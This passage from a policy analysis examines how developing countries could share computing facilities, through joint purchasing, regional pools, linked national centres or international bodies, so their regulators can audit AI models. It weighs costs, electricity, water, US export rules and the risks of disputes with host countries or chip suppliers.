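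The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. As Xinhua summarises it, the Call urges states, companies, lenders and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of Global South countries, but does not commit them to pay. The UN had planned for calls to action and pledges, not a negotiated outcome, and news reports on the summit give no sum, host country, number of accelerators or named contributor for the pools. Xinhua attributes the pools to participants and does not mention them in its summary of the Call, so a government could answer the Call, as summarised, by funding programming courses instead of accelerators.

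UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wants member states to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Gill describes it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation. The framework is meant to include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot afford these (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Common tests might help small regulators more than the pools would. If five Caribbean states used the same chatbot and accepted one another's results, one of them could audit it for all five. However, Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to get governments to agree.

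Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked whether the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that this had to be a condition of the sale. Such a switch could come from a clause in the contract or an order to local network operators, but not from a regional pool, because owning accelerators in Bridgetown does not let a government stop a model running in Virginia. The pool would help afterwards by running a substitute for the services the government had cut off.

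Any country that hosts a pool will also need people to defend it, because a building that holds several governments' test results and patient records would attract hackers. Gill cites the *World Development Report 2026*, which counts 500 computer incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

### A buyers' alliance modelled on Gavi

The most detailed plan for joint purchasing, *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, borrows from Gavi, the vaccine alliance. The draft paper, from ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute that studies technology and society, explains that Gavi combines many countries' demand into one large, predictable market. This lets it negotiate lower prices and encourages new manufacturers to enter. Recipient countries pay a share of the cost that rises as they get richer, until they pay all of it.

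ITS Rio's alliance would do the same for computing. It would raise money from governments, companies and philanthropies, partly by selling bonds, and set up regional hubs that offer machines and training. Its board would include governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society. Gavi's board has 28 members: 18 representatives of institutions and groups, nine independent experts and the chief executive. The draft treats this as a model of inclusion, but Velasco and colleagues at Oxford compared development funds and found that donors had disproportionate influence over Gavi.

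The proposal seems to have gone no further than a draft. It suggested a launch at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but Current AI, a coalition that funds shared data and open-source tools, was launched there instead. Gavi also came after a false start. Its predecessor, the Children's Vaccine Initiative, was founded in 1990 but could not raise enough money and had tensions with the World Health Organization.

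A larger difficulty is that poor countries' demand for computing is tiny compared with the market. Shikoh Gitau, founder of the Kenyan technology company Qhala, presented an estimate of Africa's needs at a summit session in New Delhi in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) reports the figure as 2.5 million GPU-hours a year. About 285 accelerators could supply that if they ran day and night, or 480 at 60% utilisation. Even 480 would be only about 0.003% of the world's installed capacity, which is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s. An order that small would not lead Nvidia to change its prices or a new chipmaker to enter the market.

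The report of the session says that the need Gitau estimated will scale to 7.5 million hours over three years, which may mean growth or simply three years at 2.5 million. It also says that Africa has access to only about 5% of what it needs. That would be 125,000 hours a year, or about 14 accelerators running all year, for a continent that includes South Africa's commercial data centres, so the index must leave out many users. Still, a donor can respond to a number more easily than to a general plea for GPUs. Gitau said that having an estimate led to negotiations with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and Italy over 1.5 million GPU-hours.

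A few hundred accelerators are enough to get a discount from a cloud company, even if they cannot reshape the chip market. At the same session, Shaun Seow, who heads the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, recommended this more modest version, in which buyers combine demand, negotiate a better price with cloud providers and subsidise organisations that work for the public good. A joint contract could also secure terms that a small country could not get alone, such as notice before a model changes. But the buyers would still depend on the cloud company, which could close an account they had already paid for if the two sides fell out. The vaccine analogy does not hold here, because a manufacturer cannot take back vaccinations already given.

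Auditors would also be minor customers of any such alliance. If each audit took 220 accelerator-hours, as in the worked example, ten audits a year in each of Africa's 54 countries would take about 119,000 hours, less than 5% of Gitau's figure. ITS Rio describes the problem as companies in the Global South being unable to afford to train models. An alliance built for those companies would buy what they need, which might not suit regulators.

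### India's public accelerators and MAITRI

India has far more computing to share than most developing countries. At the New Delhi session, Deepali Khanna of the Rockefeller Foundation said that the government's IndiaAI Mission was mobilising more than 38,000 GPUs as public infrastructure. They are public mainly in the sense of who may use them, since private data centre companies supply most of the machines. The government selects the suppliers and subsidises the users. In 2025 it advertised a price of about 65 rupees per accelerator-hour, less than a dollar. At that rate, the 220-hour audit would cost roughly $165, a quarter of what it would cost at the $3 an hour assumed earlier.

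The scheme's main purpose is to build Indian AI. In one of its largest early allocations, it gave the start-up Sarvam 4,096 accelerators to develop a language model for Indian languages. That many accelerators could run more than 400 audits in a day, if each audit took 220 accelerator-hours. An Indian regulator would therefore need very little of the scheme's computing time. It would find it harder to get access to the systems it wanted to test, which Amnesty International could not get in Telangana.

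India's 38,000 accelerators could also supply Gitau's estimate of Africa's annual need in less than three days. MAITRI (Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure), which India proposed at the summit, might be a way to share them. Saurabh Garg, the senior Indian official who, with Kenya and Egypt, chaired the working group behind it, described it as a platform for shared access to computing, data and models. Countries could adopt, customise and build on it.

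Garg also called MAITRI voluntary, non-binding and modular, so each country would choose the parts that suited it, and none, including India, would have to contribute any accelerator time. The result would be closest to linked national centres, but without promised hours it would do little more than list machines that belong to others. It could become much more useful if India set aside, say, half of one percent of its accelerators for foreign regulators. That would be 190 chips, about the size of the regional pool considered earlier. The regulators would then depend on the Indian government and on the Indian companies that run the machines.

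Garg said that most countries in the working group wanted agency in AI as well as access to it. A guest account in someone else's scheme gives them access, but agency would require at least a say in the rules, such as a vote on who gets time when the machines are full.

Seow doubted that countries could practically share machines over long distances, because a signal takes 50 to 100 milliseconds to travel between India and Indonesia. That delay would greatly slow the training of one model across two countries, since the accelerators have to exchange results constantly and would spend much of their time waiting. Linked centres can therefore share a queue of jobs but cannot easily act as one machine. The delay hardly matters for an audit, because the auditor can send a file of 5,000 questions in the evening and collect the answers the next day.

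Seow's stronger objection concerns laws that keep data inside a country. An Indonesian health regulator may not be allowed to send patient records to India, however fast the connection. Sometimes it could send invented records instead. If the model being tested has open weights, the regulator could also download it and run it in Indonesia, since moving a 140-gigabyte model file across a border is easier than moving a million medical histories. That requires a computer in Indonesia, which is a reason to prefer linked centres to a distant pool.

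Martin Tisné, the founder of Current AI, warned the session about "white elephant" data centres that stand idle for lack of suitable data, models and skills. An oversight pool would run this risk if its founders sized it by what a donor would buy. If they sized it by the number of audits that members could staff, most regions would begin with a few servers.

### The UNDP and DFINITY pilots

In August 2026, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) announced pilots with the DFINITY Foundation to test hosting public services without the large American cloud companies. DFINITY is a Swiss organisation that develops the Internet Computer, a network of machines in many locations with different owners. Sabin (2026), in *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants*, reports that UNDP planned to select five countries within about a month, probably in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Each government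 would propose a problem, and UNDP and DFINITY would help turn it into a working project. Pakistan was already running several applications on DFINITY's technology.

One possible project would use AI to analyse medical scans of about 200,000 patients while the government kept control of the data. This would protect the patients from a foreign cloud company, but somebody would still have to compare the AI's readings with confirmed diagnoses to find out whether it missed more tumours in women than in men. If the government also held the model and the logs, an auditor could make this comparison without asking a company's permission, which would be an improvement over a closed system.

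The pilots are separate national projects, but a pool could use the idea they test, which is to spread operational control so widely that no single company can shut a service down. DFINITY's founder, Dominic Williams, told Axios that a country whose cloud and AI had a "kill switch" could "grind to a halt" if someone used it. But a government that builds its services with DFINITY's tools depends on the foundation, or someone with the same skills, to maintain the software, and it would have to rewrite its applications to move them elsewhere.

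UNDP will judge the pilots by their cost, their ease of use and whether the participating officials think the technology is worth expanding. These are sensible tests of a product, but they would not show whether a service can keep running after a dispute with a supplier, or whether a regulator can inspect it. UNDP could test both at little cost by disconnecting one supplier for a day and asking an outsider to audit one application. The officials' opinion also deserves some caution, because their own governments will have proposed the projects.

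### A multinational developer and a Chinese-led organisation

Some proposals for international facilities go well beyond testing. A blueprint from Oxford, for example, describes a multinational developer through which several countries would build advanced AI models together. Members might then have a right to hold the weights of a leading model, and could examine everything inside it. Auditors of public services that used the joint model would then have access to its weights, which extra hardware cannot give them for closed models.

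Jointly training a frontier model would be an extremely expensive way to get an auditable chatbot. One training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 69 million accelerator-hours at the speed assumed earlier, or 28 times what Gitau estimates Africa needs in a year. Joint ownership would also create a conflict of interest, because a finance ministry that had put $500 million into a model would not want its own regulator to find the model unsafe. Auditors from outside the member countries would therefore have to do the audits.

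In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a more general body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government offered Shanghai as its headquarters. China presented it partly as a way to share the benefits of AI with the Global South. Membership would not in itself provide computing power. Its usefulness to auditors would depend on whether members are guaranteed a fixed number of hours, whose machines they would use, and whether the host could refuse a user.

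Chinese-supplied computing would protect members from an American order like the one that shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, because such an order would not stop a Chinese company from running a Chinese open-weight model on Chinese chips. But China can also compel its companies to hand over data, and a regulator testing a Chinese model on a Chinese company's machines would be in much the same position as one testing Google's model on Google's cloud. A country with access to both American and Chinese machines could test each side's models on the other side's hardware. This would be awkward to organise, but neither maker could easily see the work.

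### How EuroHPC divides a shared machine

Europe has shared time on jointly funded computers for years. The EU and participating countries pay for them through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. EuroHPC owns the most powerful machines, and an institution in the host country operates each one. This arrangement combines a regional pool with an international facility. Under EuroHPC's 2021 regulation, the EU's share of a machine's time is proportional to its share of the costs, and the host country or group of countries gets the rest.

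Half of the computing time on LUMI, a large supercomputer in Finland, goes to users from across Europe, who apply to EuroHPC. The countries in the LUMI consortium split the other half in proportion to what each paid, and each country distributes its share domestically. A Belgian scientist can therefore apply through either a European competition or a Belgian one.

A similar rule would give small states enough time for audits. A pool of 200 accelerators available 70% of the time would supply about 1.2 million hours a year. A state that paid 1% of the costs would get 12,000 of those hours, enough for 55 audits of the size in the worked example but not for heavier research. Training a pair of models with 7 billion weights takes 117,000 hours, nearly ten years of that state's share, so members would have to combine their time and agree on the research question.

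How soon a regulator can start matters more than how many hours it gets. Scientific computing centres often collect applications by a deadline and ask experts to rank them. Physicists can plan around this, but a regulator that has just received complaints about wrong dosage advice cannot wait for the next round. EuroHPC's rules allow emergency access outside the ordinary competition. An oversight pool could do the same, or keep one server free at all times, which would take up 4% of a 200-accelerator pool. National shares also help, because a regulator could use its own country's allocation without persuading a foreign panel.

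EuroHPC divides time among countries that can mostly pay for their share. If a poorer region divided time strictly by contribution, a country that paid nothing would get nothing. The members could instead divide a fifth of the time equally and the rest by contribution. With ten members, each would get at least 2% of the total, or about 24,500 hours in the example, whatever it paid. The largest contributors would subsidise the others and would probably ask for more control in return.

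### When the host quarrels with a member

A dispute is a better test of these arrangements than their founding documents are. Suppose six countries share 240 accelerators equally, and one member's regulator is halfway through an audit when that member falls out with another country in the group, which hosts the shared machines if there is a host. In a separate dispute, the government of the country that supplied the chips objects to the same member. The table shows what the member could lose in each case.

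| Form | Quarrel with the host or another member | Objection from the chip supplier's government |
|---|---|---|
| Joint purchasing of rented time | Little, unless the data centre is in that country | Everything, perhaps the same day |
| Joint purchasing of hardware | Nothing it already has | Repairs and new chips |
| Regional pool | Its whole share | Its whole share, if the operator complies |
| Linked national centres | Time at one of the five other centres | New chips, and perhaps time at the other centres |
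| Single international facility | Nothing, unless the host breaks the treaty | Its whole share, if the organisation complies |

A regional pool works least well when a member is in a dispute with the host country. The members' committee may have the sole right to suspend a user, but the engineers live in the host country and will probably obey its government. The host can also obstruct the member without touching the computers, for instance by refusing visas to the member's staff or holding their equipment at customs. The member is then no less dependent than if it rented from an American company, but it depends on a neighbour with which it may have a border dispute instead of a distant supplier with commercial reasons to be reliable.

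With linked centres, the member keeps its own 40 accelerators and can still use four of the other five centres, but it loses some ability to run large jobs. The 7-billion-weight experiment takes 24 days in a pool of 200 accelerators and 122 days at one centre with 40. The experiment consists of two separate models, so two centres could train one each and finish in 61 days. The smaller centres make no practical difference for ordinary audits.

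Switzerland's experience shows that a country can keep using a share it bought in a supercomputer after a dispute ends its membership of the wider programme. Switzerland dropped out of EuroHPC, the European supercomputing programme, in 2021, when its relations with the EU had deteriorated. Swiss scientists kept using the LUMI supercomputer through the share that Switzerland had bought as a member of the LUMI consortium. However, the dispute was with the EU and not with Finland, which operates the machine, so the case doesn't show what would happen in a dispute with the host country.

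A treaty can give an international facility stronger protection, such as immunity for its premises and staff. SESAME, an international research centre in Jordan that produces intense X-rays for experiments, has Iran, Israel and the Palestinian Authority among its members. Governments that do not recognise one another have shared its machine since it opened in 2017. This is encouraging, but SESAME's research, such as experiments on proteins, does not threaten anyone. A regulator's tests at a shared computing facility might embarrass a company that the host country was trying to attract, which would give the host a motive to interfere that Jordan has never had at SESAME.

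### When the chip supplier's government objects to a user

A pool can make a member's position worse if the country that sold the chips objects to that member. Suppose the United States wants a six-country pool to exclude a member whose government is under sanctions. The installed chips would keep working, but American officials could refuse to license repairs, software updates and replacements while the member remained. The other five countries would then have a strong reason to expel it. If the member had bought the same chips and kept them at home, it would have risked only its own supply.

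The pressure also works before any dispute. To avoid endangering their next purchase, a pool's managers might refuse to admit a controversial country or to host a test that an American company disliked. Outsiders would not see these refusals, because there would be no order or cancelled contract.

A single international facility concentrates the risk further because one licence covers all its machines. A treaty with Jordan or Barbados does not bind the United States unless it joins, in which case it gets a vote on how the facility operates. Sanctions can also interfere with payments to a facility. At SESAME, they made it difficult for Iran to pay its dues, even though Iran remained a member and the governments imposing the sanctions had no control over the machine.

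Linked centres cope better because each country makes its own decision. One may expel the sanctioned member's users to protect its chip supply, while another that has just bought chips and needs no more for three years lets them stay. The centres could also buy from different suppliers. If four used Nvidia chips and two used Huawei's, neither the United States nor China could halt new supplies to all six. But even without a dispute, engineers would have to maintain two sets of software, and some models would run badly on one type of chip.

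On these tests, countries reduce their dependence most by buying hardware jointly, each keeping its share at home, and linking their national centres for larger jobs. Renting computing time jointly lowers the price but leaves them just as dependent on the company that provides it. A regional pool makes members dependent on the host instead of a company, which can still be a good exchange if the host is a trusted neighbour and members have bought rights to their shares rather than received them as favours. An international facility protects members from the host better than a regional pool does, but it leaves them just as exposed to the chip supplier, and governments would need years to negotiate it.

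This ranking favours countries that can run a centre. The smallest states, which the Bridgetown proposal is partly aimed at, have no centre to link. They could combine the two approaches by keeping one server at home for routine tests and sending only occasional large jobs to a pool. If the host closed their accounts, the large jobs would have to wait, but their regulators could continue routine audits.

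## What a shared facility costs and what could block it

A small state that keeps one server at home and sends its large jobs to a regional pool has to help pay for both. According to premise 5, states can afford this. Whether they can depends on how much the machines are used as well as on the price of the chips, because the owners pay for an accelerator even when it is idle. An hour of work on a little-used machine can cost three times as much as an hour on a busy one.

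### The cost of a useful hour

The cost of a useful accelerator-hour is a year's spending on one accelerator, divided by the hours it spends on real work that year:

Cost per useful accelerator-hour = (yearly capital + power + staff and network) / (8,760 hours × utilisation)

All amounts are per accelerator, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Yearly capital is the installed price, including a share of the server, cabling and building, divided by the number of years the hardware stays worth running.

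Suppose several countries buy 1,024 accelerators at $40,000 each and use them for four years. They pay about $41 million up front, or $10,000 per accelerator per year. If each accelerator draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and electricity costs $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, power adds $1,472 a year. Staff and network connections add $2,000. The total is $13,472 per accelerator per year, so an hour of use costs $1.71 at 90% utilisation and $5.13 at 30%.

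These inputs are illustrative, and some are probably too optimistic. The table changes them one at a time. The formula leaves out interest, so one row assumes the countries borrow the money at 10% and repay it in equal instalments over four years.

| Inputs | Up-front cost | 90% utilisation | 60% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $41 million | $1.71 | $2.56 | $5.13 |
| 2.3 kilowatts each, in a hot climate | $41 million | $1.83 | $2.74 | $5.48 |
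| Borrowing at 10% | $41 million | $2.04 | $3.06 | $6.12 |
| Three-year life | $41 million | $2.13 | $3.20 | $6.39 |
| $70,000 each | $72 million | $2.66 | $3.99 | $7.98 |

The last row uses an industry price. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying in October that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure "costs about $50 billion", which is $50 million per megawatt, or $70,000 for every 1.4 kilowatts. Huang was presumably describing new systems, which do much more work per kilowatt than an H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022. If they did twice as much, an H100's worth of work would cost half the figure in the table.

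### Owning compared with renting

A pool competes with the rental market. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different samples, so the gap does not measure the discount a buyer could expect. With the original inputs, owning is cheaper than renting at the completed-rental price if the cluster is busy more than 56% of the time, and cheaper than renting at the advertised price if it is busy more than 44% of the time. At $70,000 per accelerator, these thresholds rise to 87% and 68%, though the better chips would lower them again.

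Audits alone would use too little of the cluster to make owning it cheaper than renting. Ten audits a year in each of Africa's 54 countries, at 220 accelerator-hours each, would occupy the 1,024 accelerators 1.3% of the time, at a cost of $116 per hour used. Even the 2.5 million hours a year that Shikoh Gitau of Qhala estimated for the whole of Africa would keep the cluster only 28% busy. Owning the cluster would cost $13.8 million a year, while renting those 2.5 million hours at $2.74 each would cost $6.9 million.

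Customers who commit for longer pay less. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that contracts of three to six months bring data centre companies about $40 million per megawatt per year, while five-year contracts bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million, a quarter to just under half as much. But a customer on a five-year contract pays for idle hours too, just as an owner does. The cheapest five-year contract would save a pool money only if the pool used the computers more than a quarter of the time, assuming it could otherwise buy exactly the hours it needed at the short-term price. The customers signing these long contracts are companies like Microsoft, and a pool needing a megawatt or two would probably get worse terms.

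Rental prices can change a lot during a machine's life. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of computing power in late 2026. If the rental price of an H100 fell to $2 an hour, owning one at the original cost would pay off only above 77% utilisation. A surplus could also let a pool buy unsold servers cheaply, so it favours buyers who have not yet committed to a purchase.

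Falling GPU rental prices would not necessarily help a regulator who tests closed models through an API, because that regulator pays for tokens. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and GPU rental prices moved in opposite directions during the year. A regulator who uses one to budget for the other can be badly wrong.

### Unreliable electricity

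Power makes up 11% of the yearly cost in the worked example, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of a useful hour by only 11%. Power cuts are a bigger problem. If the grid is down for a fifth of the year and the facility has no backup, the share of time the cluster is busy falls from 90% to 72%, and the cost of a useful hour rises from $1.71 to $2.14. A sudden failure can also destroy hours of work on a long job unless the software regularly saves its progress.

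Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, modelled a cluster of exactly this size in the United Arab Emirates, Bangladesh, India and Kenya. They start from a server with eight H100s, which draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and multiply by the ratio of a facility's total power to the power its computers use. This ratio is about 1.2 for a new large data centre and 1.8 for an ordinary one in a hot climate, so the cluster needs between 1.57 and 2.35 megawatts. They call their estimates conservative lower bounds, but 10.2 kilowatts is the server's maximum draw, and a pool that was idle most of the time would use less.

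A couple of megawatts is a real burden on a weak grid, though it is tiny compared with the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which Syed and colleagues compare to Kenya's entire generating capacity. Bangladesh's grid reaches almost everyone but is unreliable, and the country's draft AI policy calls for central purchasing of GPUs without specifying how the grid would carry the load. Half of Africa's population lacks reliable electricity, so a government there would have to explain why a computing centre had priority over a clinic.

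Diesel generators can cover the gaps. A generator burns roughly 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, which would cost $0.36 at $1.20 a litre, three times the grid price in the example. If it ran a fifth of the time, it would add only about seven cents to each accelerator-hour, excluding the cost of the generator itself. The pollution is harder to justify. Burning 0.3 litres of diesel releases about 0.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 0.7 for a kilowatt-hour from Bangladesh's grid, so Syed and colleagues' estimate that diesel emits two to three times as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as even the dirtiest national grids looks too high. But generators also produce soot and fumes near people's homes.

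An audit can usually wait until the power comes back, so a facility built for audits could save money by installing batteries that allow an orderly shutdown instead of generators that keep every accelerator running during an outage.

### Heat and water

Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water. The table gives the model's results for 1,024 accelerators running at full power all year, using the higher of the two power estimates.

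| Country | Water with evaporative cooling | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 million litres | 9,624 tonnes |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 million litres | 14,330 tonnes |
| India | 22.9 million litres | 13,795 tonnes |
| Kenya | 13.7 million litres | 1,964 tonnes |

The cluster in the Emirates would use as much water as 940 people need. Syed and colleagues also cite an estimate that a one-megawatt data centre uses 25.5 million litres a year, which would meet the needs of about 800 people for that year. The comparison they quote, "enough for the daily needs of 300,000 people", refers to a single day. A village or farmers drawing on the same well would notice the loss, but a cluster of this size would not empty a national reservoir.

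Immersion cooling, which submerges the electronics in a liquid that does not conduct electricity, would cut the Emirati cluster's water use to 0.57 million litres, but it needs special equipment and people who can maintain it. Bangladesh has plenty of water, but more than a fifth of the country floods in an average year, and arsenic contaminates much of the groundwater. Syed and colleagues scored 15 actual and planned data centre sites for climate risk. Dhaka came out worst and Konza, near Nairobi, best.

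The countries in a pool could put the machines where electricity is clean and water is less scarce. About 90% of Kenya's electricity comes from clean sources, mainly geothermal plants, so a cluster there emits about a seventh as much carbon as one in Bangladesh. But the cleanest site could belong to a government that other members distrust, and Bangladesh's draft policy would keep health, biometric and financial data in the country.

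Clean power can also be an argument for renting abroad. Syed and colleagues estimate that the same work would emit 412 tonnes in Sweden. The true gap is probably wider, because they assume the same 1.8 ratio there, and a large cloud company's data centre would need less power for cooling. They conclude that no country can maximise its sovereignty over AI, minimise environmental damage and keep water and power affordable for its citizens at the same time. Four cases are not enough to prove that, and the conflict, though severe for a country trying to host the world's largest data centres, is slight for one with a few servers.

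### Hardware life and scarce operators

Capital makes up three-quarters of the yearly cost, so that cost depends heavily on how long the hardware is assumed to last. Accelerators usually become obsolete before they break, because newer ones do the same work for less money and power. If customs, construction and a late power connection delay the opening by a year, the owners lose a quarter of a four-year life.

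Rental prices give some reason to think that a four-year life is pessimistic. Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, and customers were still paying $2.74 an hour for it in October 2026. An auditor can also keep using old chips as long as the model being tested fits on them. With a six-year life, the cost at 30% utilisation falls from $5.13 to $3.86. But the owners would then need spare parts for chips that the manufacturer may no longer support, and the largest new open-weight models might not fit on the old servers.

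Skilled operating staff may be harder to obtain than chips. In the worked example, $2,000 per accelerator comes to about $2 million a year, which could pay for a capable team and a good network connection. At the same rate, a 32-accelerator facility would have only $64,000 a year. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. A small facility would therefore have to close its help desk at night or depend on a contractor abroad, in which case the members could lose operational control.

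CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* argues that the necessary upgrades often require more capital and technical capacity than governments can mobilise quickly, and that sustained AI work is infeasible without outside support. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts on public computing in Canada, the EU, India, the UK and the United States. It recommends planning hardware and skills together and coordinating both with energy and water supplies. All but one of the places studied are rich, so a poorer region would probably find this coordination harder.

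### Idle machines in the first years

New facilities are rarely fully used at first, since users have to learn that the machines exist, apply for time and adapt their software. If the 1,024 accelerators were 10% busy in the first year, 30% in the second, 50% in the third and 70% in the fourth, use would average 40% over the four years and a useful hour would cost $3.84.

The members could instead start with 256 accelerators and add 256 each year. The same work would then keep the installed machines 64% busy on average, and the cost would fall to $2.40, below the October rental price. This fits Davies and Vipra's advice to set long-term targets and budgets but stay flexible about delivery. But buying in four stages gives the chip supplier's government four chances to refuse. Members who fear a refusal may reasonably buy more machines at the start, even if some sit idle.

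Evidence on how heavily lower-income countries use their public clusters is hard to find, and programmes in richer places are a poor substitute. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reviews programmes in the United States, China, the EU and India. Nagar and Eaves calculate that the American pilot for giving researchers access to AI computing had the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, probably too few for the country's researchers. EuroHPC has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and gives researchers free computing time. The review covers budgets and capacity but not utilisation. Its evidence suggests that a public cluster will fill up where thousands of researchers already know how to use one, but some of the capacity might sit idle in a region with only a few dozen such researchers.

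A shared facility may also be fully used, but not for oversight. Davies and Vipra found that most existing programmes mainly serve researchers. They consider facilities designed for AI effective for AI safety research, among other things, so audits would fit there. Researchers and start-ups could keep a facility busy while regulators paid only for the hours they used, provided that regulators could interrupt other users' work for urgent cases.

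Vouchers for commercial machines spare the state much of the risk of paying for idle hardware. India's subsidised accelerators come from 14 cloud providers, according to Syed and colleagues. If the state pays only for the hours people use, the providers bear the loss on unused hours. Davies and Vipra warn that such schemes may simply subsidise established companies and cannot create sovereignty on their own.

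### American export rules

A pool with money, electricity and staff may still be unable to buy chips. The US Commerce Department introduced new rules on advanced accelerators on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rules formally abolish a Biden-era scheme that would have required licences for exports worldwide but was never enforced. Whether a pool needs a licence now depends mainly on where it is, who owns it and whom it serves.

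Exporters need a licence to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. The commerce secretary can add more countries. Older licence requirements also apply to three groups of countries, which the regulations call D:1, D:4 and D:5 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Egypt and Pakistan have long been in D:4. Kenya and Barbados are in none of the three groups, so either would be an easier host for a shared pool.

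Companies based in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for the five named countries if the exporter files certain reports. Amazon can therefore expand its Brazilian data centres without a licence, while a Brazilian public university needs one to buy the same chips. The rule is meant to stop chips from being diverted to China, but in these countries it makes renting computing power from an American company easier than owning the chips.

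The other new requirement concerns remote users. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (group D:5), or that have a parent company there. China is the main target, but the group has also included poor countries such as Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan, which are natural candidates for a shared facility.

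A multinational pool would not need a separate licence for each user under this rule, because the limit applies to the total computing power that such customers receive. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. A pool of 200 could not reach it even if all its users came from those countries. The 1,024-accelerator cluster would reach it only if customers from those countries used about three-quarters of its capacity. Newer chips score higher, so it would take fewer of them to reach the limit.

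The rule applies the limit to the combined total of "linked data centers" that share resources, balance workloads and copy data. Linked national centres might well count, so splitting the machines between countries may not avoid the limit. The rule also covers changes of use. A pool that bought chips for its members, even second-hand, would need a licence if it later sold most of its computing time to a Chinese company.

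Even pools below the limit must check who their customers are and who owns them. A pool that serves ministries and universities can do this fairly easily, but one that lets start-ups use its idle hours has to look into their investors. The rule is also unclear about public regulators, because the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "companies" in some places and "an entity" in others. Other rules, including sanctions on particular people and organisations, can still bar an individual user. When a pool needs a licence, the US government can set conditions on who may use the machines.

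The department asked for comments by 19 January 2027, and a group of poor countries could ask it to explicitly exempt public testing facilities. The present rules fall well short of banning regional pools. But they changed twice in under two years, and operators who expect to replace a facility's chips every four years have to plan for further changes.

### Chinese accelerators

A pool that bought Chinese chips would not have to apply to Washington for each purchase, but the chips may be hard to get. In August 2025, Nagar and Eaves pointed to signs that US export controls were causing shortages of high-end chips in China, where buyers were hoarding H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. If Chinese companies cannot get enough good accelerators, their suppliers have little commercial reason to send any to the Caribbean.

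Chinese chips are also weaker on average. China's shares of the world's AI chips and computing power imply that the average chip there has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Some of China's chips are downgraded Nvidia products, so the comparison is only a rough guide to Chinese designs. A pool that needed twice as many chips for the same work would also need more space and cooling, and probably more power.

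Software also adds work, because researchers designed many tools for examining a model's internals for Nvidia hardware. Engineers can adapt these tools for Chinese chips, but doing so would be a noticeable burden for a regulator with two engineers. Running an ordinary question-and-answer test on a popular open-weight model should be much easier.

Chinese hardware doesn't completely remove the American risk, either. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using certain Huawei Ascend accelerators could violate US export rules because the chips were probably designed or made with American technology. A pool that relied on American banks or software would have to take that warning seriously.

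These problems are more serious for large purchases. If the Chinese government wanted goodwill, it could spare 32 or even 200 accelerators during a shortage, but a region wanting 20,000 would be competing with China's own AI companies. Donated chips would also make the pool dependent on China for repairs and replacements, so a region would have reason to use Chinese chips for only part of its capacity.

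### The fiscal objection

Even a facility that could get its chips might be a poor use of public money. In November 2026, David Grigorian argued more broadly against expensive AI programmes in the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*. Public debt is high in much of the developing world, so governments have little room for costly AI industrial policy, and they often measure its full effect on their budgets poorly. Grigorian sees a better opportunity in adopting AI, which governments can encourage by improving governance and creating conditions for businesses to use it productively.

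A tax holiday for a foreign data centre does not appear in the budget as spending, and neither does a promise to buy electricity at a fixed price for 20 years. The costs of a donated cluster can also be easy to overlook. If a donor paid the $41 million for the 1,024 accelerators, the members would still owe about $3.6 million a year for power, staff and network connections, and would need another $41 million after four years to replace the machines.

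However, industrial policy and oversight require very different amounts of hardware. The table compares a testing facility with the regional cluster and with a cluster for building a large model. The last column uses the 25,000 accelerators that Syed and colleagues assume for frontier training, a small number compared with the largest company clusters. The testing facility's yearly cost includes $200,000 for staff and network connections, because a small facility cannot spread these costs over many machines.

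| | Testing facility | Regional cluster | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 32 | 1,024 | 25,000 |
| Up-front cost at $40,000 each | $1.3 million | $41 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost, including capital | $570,000 | $13.8 million | $337 million |
| Power needed in a hot climate | 73 kilowatts | 2.35 megawatts | 57 megawatts |
| Audits of 220 hours a year at 30% utilisation | 380 | 12,200 | 299,000 |

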